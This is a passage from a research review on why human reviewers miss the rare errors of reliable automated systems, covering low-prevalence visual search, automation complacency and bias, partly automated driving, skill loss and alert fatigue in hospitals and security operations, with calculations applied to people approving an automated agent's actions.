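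The limited data on very rare targets support the formula. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches by players of a phone game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, and Sawyer and Hancock describe a similar curve for email attacks.

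The game measured the rarity of each kind of item rather than of illegal items overall. Players also had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so they may have missed some because they did not recognize them. Reviewers of automated work are in a similar position. An agent that errs in 2% of its actions can err in dozens of ways, and a reviewer may see a particular kind of error once a year.

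### Giving up the search too early

People who search for rare targets also stop sooner, so a stricter criterion can't fully explain why they miss more. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that prevalence moves two thresholds. One is the criterion for calling an item a target once the person is looking at it. The other is a quitting threshold, which sets how long the person searches before answering "absent". In their experiment that varied prevalence in a wave, the time people took to answer "absent" rose and fell with prevalence, but the time they took to report a target did not.

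*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. *detecting rare targets*, a guide from the British security research center CREST, adds that people often look at a rare target and fail to identify it. Detection requires both looking at the target and recognizing it, so if the rate of each fell from 90% to 75%, detection would fall from 81% to 56%.

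Stopping a search early can be sensible for the same reason as a strict criterion. The expected benefit of searching for another second is the chance that a target is present, times the chance that the extra second would reveal it, times the harm of missing it. When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, this benefit is fifty times smaller at the start of the search, while the reviewer's time is worth as much as before.

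Wolfe and colleagues slowed searchers down by showing "speeding tickets" to those who answered too fast, but the searchers still missed many targets. Having two people search together did not help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists these among seven attempted remedies and reports that only one improved detection. That remedy used short periods in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, similar to the seeded errors that some organisations use. It also produced more false alarms.

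### Misses that people can take back

In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff argued that many people who miss a rare target have seen it, but after hundreds of searches that end in "absent", they press that key before they can stop themselves. To test this, the researchers had 20 people search for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the group could press another key during the next search to reverse their previous answer.

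| Share of displays with a target | Missed, no correction possible | Missed before correction | Missed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers at first missed nearly as many rare targets as those who could not, but they then corrected well over half of those misses. Almost 95% of their corrections changed "absent" to "present". Even people without the correction key seemed to know when they had missed a target. They answered the next search 161 milliseconds more slowly than the one before the target, although nobody had told them about the miss.

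These results complicate the evidence for a stricter criterion. Among people who could not correct themselves, the average detection and false-alarm rates imply a *d′* of about 3.7 at all three prevalence levels, while *c* rises from 0.59 at 50% prevalence to 1.37 at 2%. This looks like a change of criterion about three-quarters as large as an ideal observer with fixed costs would make, though that estimate rests on about six false alarms. But a habit of pressing "absent" also lowers both detections and false alarms, so signal detection measures can't distinguish a reviewer who wants more evidence from one who responds too quickly.

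Fleck and Mitroff tested only ten people per group, too few to establish their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct them. After corrections, people still missed 10% of targets at low prevalence and 4% at high prevalence, and a larger experiment might well have found that difference statistically reliable. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe published a reply titled *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*.

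Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that prevalence mattered in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and have time to catch a hasty answer. They cited a 2003 laboratory study that had found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. Evans and colleagues note that a later analysis of the same data found a change in confidence ratings consistent with a shift in criterion. In their own study, radiologists working at a clinical pace missed far more cancers when cancers were rare. Hasty keypresses probably explain much of the effect in fast laboratory tasks but less of it in slow, deliberate work. Approving a stream of prompts is closer to the fast laboratory tasks. A reviewer who clicks "approve" and sees the problem half a second later can correct the mistake only if the action is delayed or can be undone.

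### When people do not know that errors have become rare

Some experiments have found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. People also judged a wider range of faces to be threatening as threatening faces became rarer, and a wider range of proposed experiments to be unethical as unethical ones became rarer. The researchers named this effect prevalence-induced concept change.

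Feedback seems to determine which effect occurs. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed answers from 51 people. After 200 dots, the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more dots blue if they got no feedback. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

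Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behavior steady, using whatever information they can observe. Without feedback, they can only notice that they are saying "yes" less often, and may compensate by saying it more readily. With feedback, they also see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less. Habits formed under feedback can also persist after it ends. In a second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, people who did the version with feedback first did not widen their idea of the target afterwards.

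In search tasks, withholding feedback removes the low-prevalence effect more often than it reverses it. Caruso and colleagues describe recent studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, but only when they received feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a T among Ls, with a target in 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rarer. Among the 98 who received none, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms.

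Misses tripled in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment even though nobody received feedback. But before each set of 200 searches, people read on screen whether targets would be common or rare. The effect may depend on people knowing that targets are rare, and trial-by-trial feedback is just one way to find out. Radiologists rarely learn at once whether they were right, but they know how uncommon cancer is, which would explain why they still miss more cancers in the clinic.

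Someone who reviews a system with a good reputation usually knows that its errors are rare, and so is more likely to adopt the stricter criterion. A reviewer who hasn't noticed the improvement might instead start rejecting work for flaws they used to accept, which could keep the number of rejections steady.

### Computer cues in the search for rare cancers

A common response to missed targets is to have a computer point them out. Melina Kunar and colleagues have tested such cues on people without medical training who learn to find cancers in mammograms. Correct cues greatly reduce misses. But when the computer fails to mark a cancer or marks the wrong place, people miss more cancers than they do without the computer, which the researchers call over-reliance.

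Earlier systems drew a box on the image, which attracts the eye and can cover tissue. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked whether people would rely less on a message beside the image than on a box. In each of four experiments, 36 to 39 people examined 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The computer correctly flagged 20 of the cancers and gave a false alert on 90 healthy images. People confirmed every answer before it counted, so they could fix slips of the kind Fleck and Mitroff had described.

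Over-reliance persisted, but people missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely") and when it appeared only for suspected cancers. Patterson and Kunar had expected an explicit all-clear on the remaining images to discourage people from searching them thoroughly.

Some over-reliance follows from the formula for the best criterion. In these experiments, 18% of the 110 images with a computer alert contained a cancer, compared with about 5% of the 190 without one. An ideal reader with a *d′* of 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally would catch 46% of cancers without the computer. With it, the reader would catch 60% of the cancers in images with an alert and 33% of those in images without one. The computer improves this reader's overall performance, but the reader misses more of the cancers without an alert than they would have with no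 computer.

A better computer makes that worse. If it flagged 27 of the 30 cancers with the same number of false alerts, fewer than 2% of the images without an alert would contain a cancer, and the ideal reader would catch only about 15% of those cancers. Total detection would rise because the computer finds so many, but the reader would be much less useful as a check on the cancers the computer misses.

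Warnings can help people who rely too much on cues. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) first tried a bold red sentence saying that the cues could cause people to miss a cancer, but it made no difference. When half the images contained a mass, a stronger warning with an instruction to ignore the cues reduced false alarms and the misses that wrong cues caused. When only 10% of images contained one, the same warning still reduced false alarms, but people missed as many masses as before.

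## Reduced monitoring of systems that seldom fail

People in aviation blamed incidents on pilots' complacency for years before anyone measured it. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes the definition NASA uses to sort pilots' incident reports, which describes complacency as self-satisfaction that may stop people watching because they wrongly assume all is well. But an investigator who infers self-satisfaction from a missed failure can't then use it to explain why the pilot missed it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) instead counted how many failures people caught when automation behaved in different ways.

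### The flight simulation experiments

Participants did three tasks at once on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered, pumped fuel between tanks to hold it at a set level, and watched four gauges for faults. Automation did most of the gauge monitoring.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the first experiment. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from the middle of its scale. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

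The 24 participants each completed twelve ten-minute blocks. For some, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56%). For the others, it alternated between those two rates from block to block.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people caught 82% of the faults that the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. Both groups had similar, high detection rates when they first did everything by hand. The gap appeared within about 20 minutes of using the automation and then grew. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had worked with constant reliability began to catch more faults, but still fewer than the others.

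If the 33% applies at both constant levels, the person and the automation together would let these numbers of faults through:

| Automation's reliability | Faults it misses in ten minutes | Share the person catches | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 2 | 33% | 1.3 |
| Constant, 56% | 7 | 33% | 4.7 |
| Alternating between the two | 4.5 on average | 82% | 0.8 |

The alternating automation missed more than twice as many faults as the better constant automation, but fewer faults went undetected overall because people watched it more closely. If they had watched the better automation as closely, only about 0.4 faults would have gone undetected.

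When the gauges were participants' only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was very efficient and did not depend on the automation's reliability, a result that summaries of this work often omit. Participants could therefore see the faults, and they detected them poorly only when they had other work to do. The instructions may have encouraged them to neglect the gauges. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, although they also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

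Summaries also tend to be imprecise about the effect of reliability itself. Detection did not differ significantly between people whose automation consistently caught 87.5% of faults and those whose automation consistently caught 56%, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* nevertheless describes complacency in this study as greatest when reliability was high and constant. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because only about six people worked at each constant level, too few to reliably detect a moderate difference.

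The researchers had predicted that consistency would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Frequent failures alone don't explain why the alternating group did better, because people with constant 56% reliability had to catch seven faults that the automation missed in every block, and they still did poorly. A system that improves gradually over a year fits neither condition exactly, but from one day to the next it behaves more like the constant automation.

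### Whether rarer failures make monitoring worse

Other experiments did find that reliability had an effect. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, May and colleagues found in 1993 that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. But even with unreliable automation, they caught fewer than people who did the monitoring by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson reported in 2004 that complacency was more likely with highly reliable automation, particularly when people had no explanation of how it behaved.

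The automation in the founding experiment failed far more often than most real systems do. Even the better version missed a fault every five minutes on average. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested whether people would catch a failure that happened once in a 30-minute session. More people caught it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, whether they had a single simple task or combined complex monitoring with other work. People who had only the complex monitoring task did equally well early and late. The decline in the simple task looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement, so competing work is not the only reason people miss a rare failure.

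Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies under more realistic conditions. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Bailey and Scerbo concluded that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Detection was worse when the monitoring was more mentally demanding, and it declined as people gained experience with the system over three sessions. A decline that carries over from one session to the next, unlike the vigilance decrement, could explain why a reviewer catches fewer errors in June than in January.

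As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Bailey (2004) reported the same work in a dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, and added that people who said they trusted and used automation more were poorer monitors overall.

People may monitor a more reliable system poorly because they trust it or because it fails less often. The low-prevalence effect would make them miss a larger share of its failures even if they had no opinion of the system. An experimenter could separate the effects of trust and failure rate by giving people different accounts of the same system's record while keeping its actual failure rate fixed.

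Together, these studies make it likely that people monitor a system less well when it is more reliable, at least when they have other things to do. Bailey and Scerbo's results are the most relevant to a system that hardly ever fails. The 1993 experiment is the most famous of these studies, but it showed an effect of consistency, not reliability.

### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes complacency to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks understandably tends to favor the ones they do by hand, because a target drifts off center as soon as the person stops steering, while the automated gauges usually need no intervention. The review adds that favoring manual tasks may be rational when the automation is very reliable.

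A fairly small shift of attention could account for the 1993 results. A fault lasted ten seconds if it was missed. A participant who recognized every fault they looked at would catch 83% of them by glancing at the gauges every 12 seconds, and 33% by glancing every 30 seconds. These are almost exactly the detection rates of the two groups, so fatigue or an inability to recognize faults isn't needed to explain them.

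Eye-tracking studies support this explanation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman, in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated part of the screen than operators who caught them. In 1997, two teams moved the automated task to the center of the screen, where it was easier to see, but people still failed to monitor it properly. They may have had the task in view while thinking about something else.

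If the attentional account is right, people with constant reliability moved their attention to the joystick and the fuel, and should have done better at those tasks. But in the founding experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, and in 1992 they took this as evidence that the groups had not divided their effort differently. Perhaps a glance at the gauges takes so little effort that skipping it brings no measurable benefit elsewhere, or perhaps the groups were too small for a benefit to be detected.

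More competing work seems to make monitoring worse. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people each monitor several automated displays at once, under both low and high workload. Participants caught fewer automation failures when the workload was high.

Some people may also be more prone to complacency than others. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment in which 40 students did the three flight tasks for two 40-minute sessions. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about attitudes to automation were worse at monitoring the automated gauges, but they were also worse at keeping the target centered by hand. Simply moving their attention from the gauges to the manual work should not have made their manual work worse. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing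 to notice road signs, and at 0.60 with a measure of how easily people got bored. The questionnaire may therefore have identified people who are inattentive in general, so an organisation that used it to choose reviewers could not assume that it measured complacency about machines.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is closely related to complacency, and researchers do not always separate the two. An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning.

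Complacency concerns how often someone checks an automated system, while automation bias concerns how they use its output. The two overlap most when the automation gives no alert. A pilot who misses a fault because no warning light came on has made an error of omission, possibly by not checking the gauge. The 2010 review treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

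Reduced monitoring and deference to automated advice are easier to tell apart when the advice is wrong. A doctor can look carefully at a scan, notice that something doesn't fit the computer's diagnosis, and still defer to the computer. Making that doctor look more often would not help much. A person who approves an agent's actions can make the same error, since every approval request comes with an implied recommendation to go ahead.

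An automated system's misses seem to be more dangerous than its false alarms. In Foroughi and colleagues' study, people failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives people no reason to look. Reviewers who rely on automated checks to decide which cases to examine will therefore find it hardest to catch the cases that the checks wrongly pass.

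People don't always rely too much on automation. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students had to decide whether a character was a letter or a number and could leave the decision to automation that was right 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of them used it under normal conditions, and 50% did when they were busy. But its failure did not reduce the share of students using it. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure. Over-reliance in these experiments came more from reluctance to stop using the automation than from eagerness to start.

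### When automation does more of the work

Researchers have also asked whether people cope worse with failures when automation does more of the job. The degree of automation is how much of the job the system takes over, which can include gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A higher degree is expected to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. Christopher Wickens and colleagues named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

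*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, in which they found support for the trade-off. They ranked the versions of the automation within each study from least to most automated and correlated that order with how well people performed. The correlation ranges from −1, when more automation always goes with worse performance, to +1, when it always goes with better performance. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The second average is based on nine studies, five of which showed the predicted harm.

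The meta-analysis suggested that the harm is greatest when automation goes from interpreting information to choosing the action. This is plausible because people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation. The correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 across the boundary between interpreting and choosing, but only two of the studies that crossed it measured such performance, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks.

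Most of the participants in the 18 studies were students doing fairly simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that such results can't predict performance in complex systems, which in their view differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) then reported a test in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures with different amounts of computer support. More automation did not harm the crews' performance when something failed, and it improved their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening). The expected change in workload did not appear either.

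The strongest objection in Wickens and colleagues' reply was that the experiment had not tested their claim. The computer system that guided the crews through procedures never failed, and the fault they faced was a broken valve in the plant. A working support system should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the absence of harm is little evidence of what happens when the support system itself gives wrong guidance.

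They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important rather than what the current values were. Only eight crews worked in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in how they handled failures. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis included few studies of professionals in realistic settings, and they said it was an open question whether the effect extends to such settings.

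Other research on complex work is more favorable to automation. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* found that workload fell as automation increased, both in normal operation and during disruptions. Performance also varied least between people at the highest level of automation. As in the nuclear study, though, a disruption to the work differs from an error by the automation.

Even if the lumberjack effect holds everywhere, it concerns how much a system does, not how often it errs. An organisation could make an agent more accurate without giving it more authority. In practice, though, a good record often leads organisations to hand over more of the work, and people would then have to deal with both changes at once.

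### Pilots' incident reports

Field evidence from aviation supports the idea that people miss failures because they are busy with something else. Gawron describes a study by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents in NASA's reporting system between 1986 and 1992. Among errors in which someone had lost track of the situation, the main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the person. The study counted poor vigilance and over-reliance on automation separately, and both were less common.

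Gawron's example is the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. The crew were dealing with a landing-gear light and did not notice the aircraft was losing height. More crew members might not have helped if they had all turned to the same problem.

These reports can't show how often pilots monitor badly, because they leave out the failures that pilots caught and the flights on which poor monitoring had no consequences. The reasons for poor monitoring are also hard to verify. Pilots know what distracted them but may not realize that they had come to trust the autopilot too much, and they might also find distraction easier to admit to than complacency. The attentional account suggests that the two often go together, since people are more willing to turn to another task when they trust the automation.

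Experience does not prevent complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies that found complacency in expert operators as well as novices. This makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory findings as the behavior of students who didn't care about a simulated aircraft.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

Partly automated cars have let researchers study monitoring by ordinary people outside the laboratory. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies that compared partly automated driving with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

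Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation. The increase was similar on real roads and in simulators, and the researchers found no sign that missing studies had inflated it. Drivers' mental workload did not differ reliably with and without automation. This is evidence against the common picture of a supervising driver with almost nothing to do, although the workload measures did not always agree.

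The evidence that drivers take up other tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker. Vasta and Biondi report a small overall increase across eight studies, but nearly all of it came from simulators, where the effect was large (0.76 standard deviations). On real roads the effect was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Their abstract gives only the overall increase, which makes the result sound more certain than it is.

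Some studies found that drivers stayed attentive. In Gaspar and Carney (2019), drivers took slightly longer glances at the car's touchscreen when the automation was on but spent no more total time looking away from the road. Goncalves and colleagues (2020) found that drivers concentrated their gaze on the road ahead as much as in manual driving.

In nearly all the studies a researcher sat in the car, which probably discouraged people from picking up a phone. In most studies, researchers also told drivers when to use the automation. In the one study that compared this with letting drivers choose, those who chose did fewer things besides driving. People may save the automation for stretches of road where they feel they can manage it. So the results could understate or overstate distraction in everyday driving.

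Experience also seems to matter. In two of the studies, only drivers who were already used to partial automation took up more side tasks when it was on. This fits Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with a reliable system. But people who buy such cars may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show that experience changed anyone's behavior. A study that followed new owners for a year would be more convincing. Behavior may also change within a single drive. Miller and Boyle found in 2019 that glances away from the road increased over 40 minutes of partly automated driving but not over 40 minutes of manual driving.

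Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around to relieve boredom. If so, a car that needs less correction would give them more reason to look around.

The effect on safety depends on what drivers are doing when the car makes a mistake. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), an earlier review, found that drivers using automation had poorer situational awareness than manual drivers if they were also busy with other tasks. Most of the studies that Vasta and Biondi pooled measured where drivers looked or how hard they were working, not whether they caught the car's errors. Drivers who often glance away can still catch nearly everything if the glances are short and well timed, while drivers who stare at the road can fail to register a hazard. The driving evidence therefore shows that attention shifts, but it gives no detection rate to compare with the 33%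 from the flight simulation.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge warned that operators who only monitor a process will gradually lose the ability to control it. Gawron repeats a 1997 list of the drawbacks of automation that includes this loss of skill, complacency and the vigilance decrement, but gives no measurements of the skill loss.

We can't learn much from short experiments about a process that may take months. In one from the same 1992 report as the gauge experiment, 24 young adults did the flight tasks in ten-minute blocks, first by hand, then with one task automated, then by hand again. They repeated the cycle four times. Their performance was not significantly worse when they returned to manual control. People are unlikely to lose their skill with a joystick in ten minutes, and Parasuraman and colleagues noted that longer periods of automation might have different effects.

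Loss of skill probably explains little of the worse performance that the lumberjack studies found after a breakdown. Most of the participants had only recently learned their task, so they had little skill to lose. They more likely struggled because they hadn't kept track of what the system was doing. To measure loss of skill directly, researchers would have to test experienced people without the automation before they started using it and again after months of use. They would also need a comparison group that never used it, in case the work had become harder in the meantime.

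When the researchers switched off the automation in the gauge experiment, people who had been neglecting the gauges soon caught more faults. Someone who no longer knows what a fault looks like would take longer to recover.

Suppose a reviewer examines half of a system's actions and recognizes 80% of the errors in them, which gives a detection rate of 40%. If the organisation persuades the reviewer to examine every action, the rate rises to 80%. But if the reviewer's skill has faded and they now recognize only 40% of the errors they look at, examining every action gives a detection rate of only 40%.

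## Alert fatigue in hospitals and security operations centers

People are poor at watching for rare failures, so designers often add a detector that alerts a reviewer to possible problems. The reviewer then only has to respond to alerts. But when problems are rare, most alerts need no action, even if the detector is very accurate.

### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alerts

Suppose a detector flags 99% of problems and wrongly flags 1% of sound cases. The table shows the detector's results for 100,000 cases. The last column gives the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem.

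| Share of cases with a problem | Real alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

As problems become rarer, real alerts fall in proportion, but the number of false alerts hardly changes because most cases were already free of problems.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this arithmetic to software that searches records of computer activity for attacks. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare a problem is when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and raised one false alarm per 100,000 events, two-thirds of its alerts would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000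 events, it would give 100 false alerts a day, and only 2% of its alerts would be real. The detector in the table would give about 1,000 false alerts a day at this site, and roughly one alert in 500 would be real.

Axelsson expected a site's security officer to ignore a hundred alerts a day, even if that was few enough to check, because experience would teach the officer that they meant nothing. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on research from power stations, paper mills and large ships that seemed to indicate that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, since faster computers would log more events without a matching rise in intrusions.

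The same arithmetic applies to people who approve an automated system's actions. If every action needs approval, the share of requests that matter equals the system's error rate, *p*, so that share falls as the system improves.

A filter that asks only about suspicious actions raises that share. The ratio of requests that matter to requests that don't is

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (share of errors flagged / share of sound actions flagged)

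If *p* falls from 1% to 0.1%, the first term shrinks about tenfold. To keep half of the requests meaningful, engineers would also have to cut the share of sound actions that the filter flags from 1% to 0.1%. So the filter has to improve about as fast as the system it screens.

### What people learn from alerts and from silence

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on a detector. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means relaxing when none does. In the simplest account, false alarms weaken compliance because people learn that an alert usually means nothing, while misses weaken reliance because people learn that silence doesn't guarantee safety. But Ancker and colleagues cite research suggesting that frequent false alarms can also worsen overall performance by dividing people's attention.

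Reviewers have far more chances to learn about false alarms than about misses, because checking a false alarm reveals that it was false, while a miss may never come to light. When problems are rare, a detector is also nearly always right when it raises no alert. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, even if a detector caught only 10% of intrusions, more than 99.99% of the events it didn't flag would be free of intrusions. A reviewer could use this nearly useless detector for months without a reason to doubt it.

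When a system improves but its detector stays the same, reviewers have less reason to act on an alert (compliance) and more reason to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert (reliance). A reviewer who adjusts to both changes will check fewer alerts and spend less time looking at anything unflagged. Both adjustments are reasonable, but each lowers the detection rate, *h*.

Ancker and colleagues suggest that response rates could reflect probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as doing so is useful. Suppose reviewers with the detector in the table behave this way and can't tell real alerts from false ones before checking them. When *p* is 1%, they check half the alerts and catch about half the errors. When *p* is 0.1%, they check 9% of the alerts and catch about 9% of the errors. The improved system is still safer, but although it makes a tenth as many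 errors, the number that escape per 100,000 actions falls less than sixfold, from about 505 to 91.

If people matched this closely, *h* would keep falling toward zero as *p* did, even if nobody was tired, bored or overworked. Matching would also be a poor way to handle serious errors. If missing an error is 100 times as bad as making a check, the reviewer should check every alert even when only 9% are real.

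### Doctors who override medication alerts

Prescribing software may warn a doctor that a drug interacts with another one, that the patient is allergic to it, or that the dose is wrong. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues cite, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinicians in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. It cites override rates of 58% to 95% in earlier studies and 91% to 96% in recent ones. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed a lower rate in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*. They watched prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital override 69% of 199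 alerts.

Whether alert fatigue has done harm depends on which alerts doctors override, not just how many, so a high override rate alone does not show that they are ignoring useful warnings. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* quotes van der Sijs's definition of alert fatigue, in which relevant alerts may be "unjustifiably overridden along with clinically irrelevant ones" by a worn-down clinician.

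Suppose doctors receive 1,000 alerts, 100 of which call for a change to the prescription, and override 900. If they read carefully, they may have accepted exactly the 100 that mattered. If they clicked without reading, they would have accepted about ten of those 100 by chance, but the override rate would still be 90%.

Researchers have to examine patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, therefore treated appropriateness as a separate question in their systematic review. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, also asked whether each alert should have appeared at all. That matters because a pointless alert takes up some of a doctor's attention even when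 the doctor correctly overrides it.

Ancker and colleagues note that many overrides are appropriate because doctors know things about their patients that the software does not take into account. They also describe a small study in which experts judged whether overrides of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harm than any override rate because it links excess alerts to wrong decisions.

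An override rate can improve without any change in behavior. When a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. If the hospital had removed half of its alerts, all of which the pharmacists would have overridden, the rate would have fallen by the same amount even if they were no more attentive than before. For every 100 original alerts, they would still accept seven, but only 50 alerts would remain, so they would accept 14% and override 86%. They would still save the time they had spent dismissing the removed alerts.

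### Overload or repetition

Ancker and colleagues tested their two explanations of alert fatigue, overload and desensitization, with records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City. The records covered January 2010 to June 2013 and included about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them.

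If overload were the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. The researchers couldn't judge more than a million alerts by hand, so they estimated uninformative alerts by counting repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. If desensitization were the cause, clinicians should respond well to a new reminder at first and then gradually stop.

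Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. It did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year.

If extra reminders cause lower acceptance rates, adding more can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Going from three reminders per visit to four would give clinicians a third more reminders but cut the acceptance rate by 30%, so they would accept about 7% fewer in total. The median clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit.

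Only six new reminders had run long enough to test for desensitization. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for just one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. That drop probably had another cause, since patients who came in late in the season were more likely to have had the vaccine elsewhere.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that the results fit overload and do not support desensitization. But the evidence for overload has a serious weakness, because cause and effect could run the other way. A reminder that a clinician ignores may appear again at the next visit, so overriding could cause reminders to repeat and accumulate, rather than result from them. Desensitization would also predict a weaker response to repeats. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload predicts, although the researchers suspect that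 this reflects patients who take many drugs.

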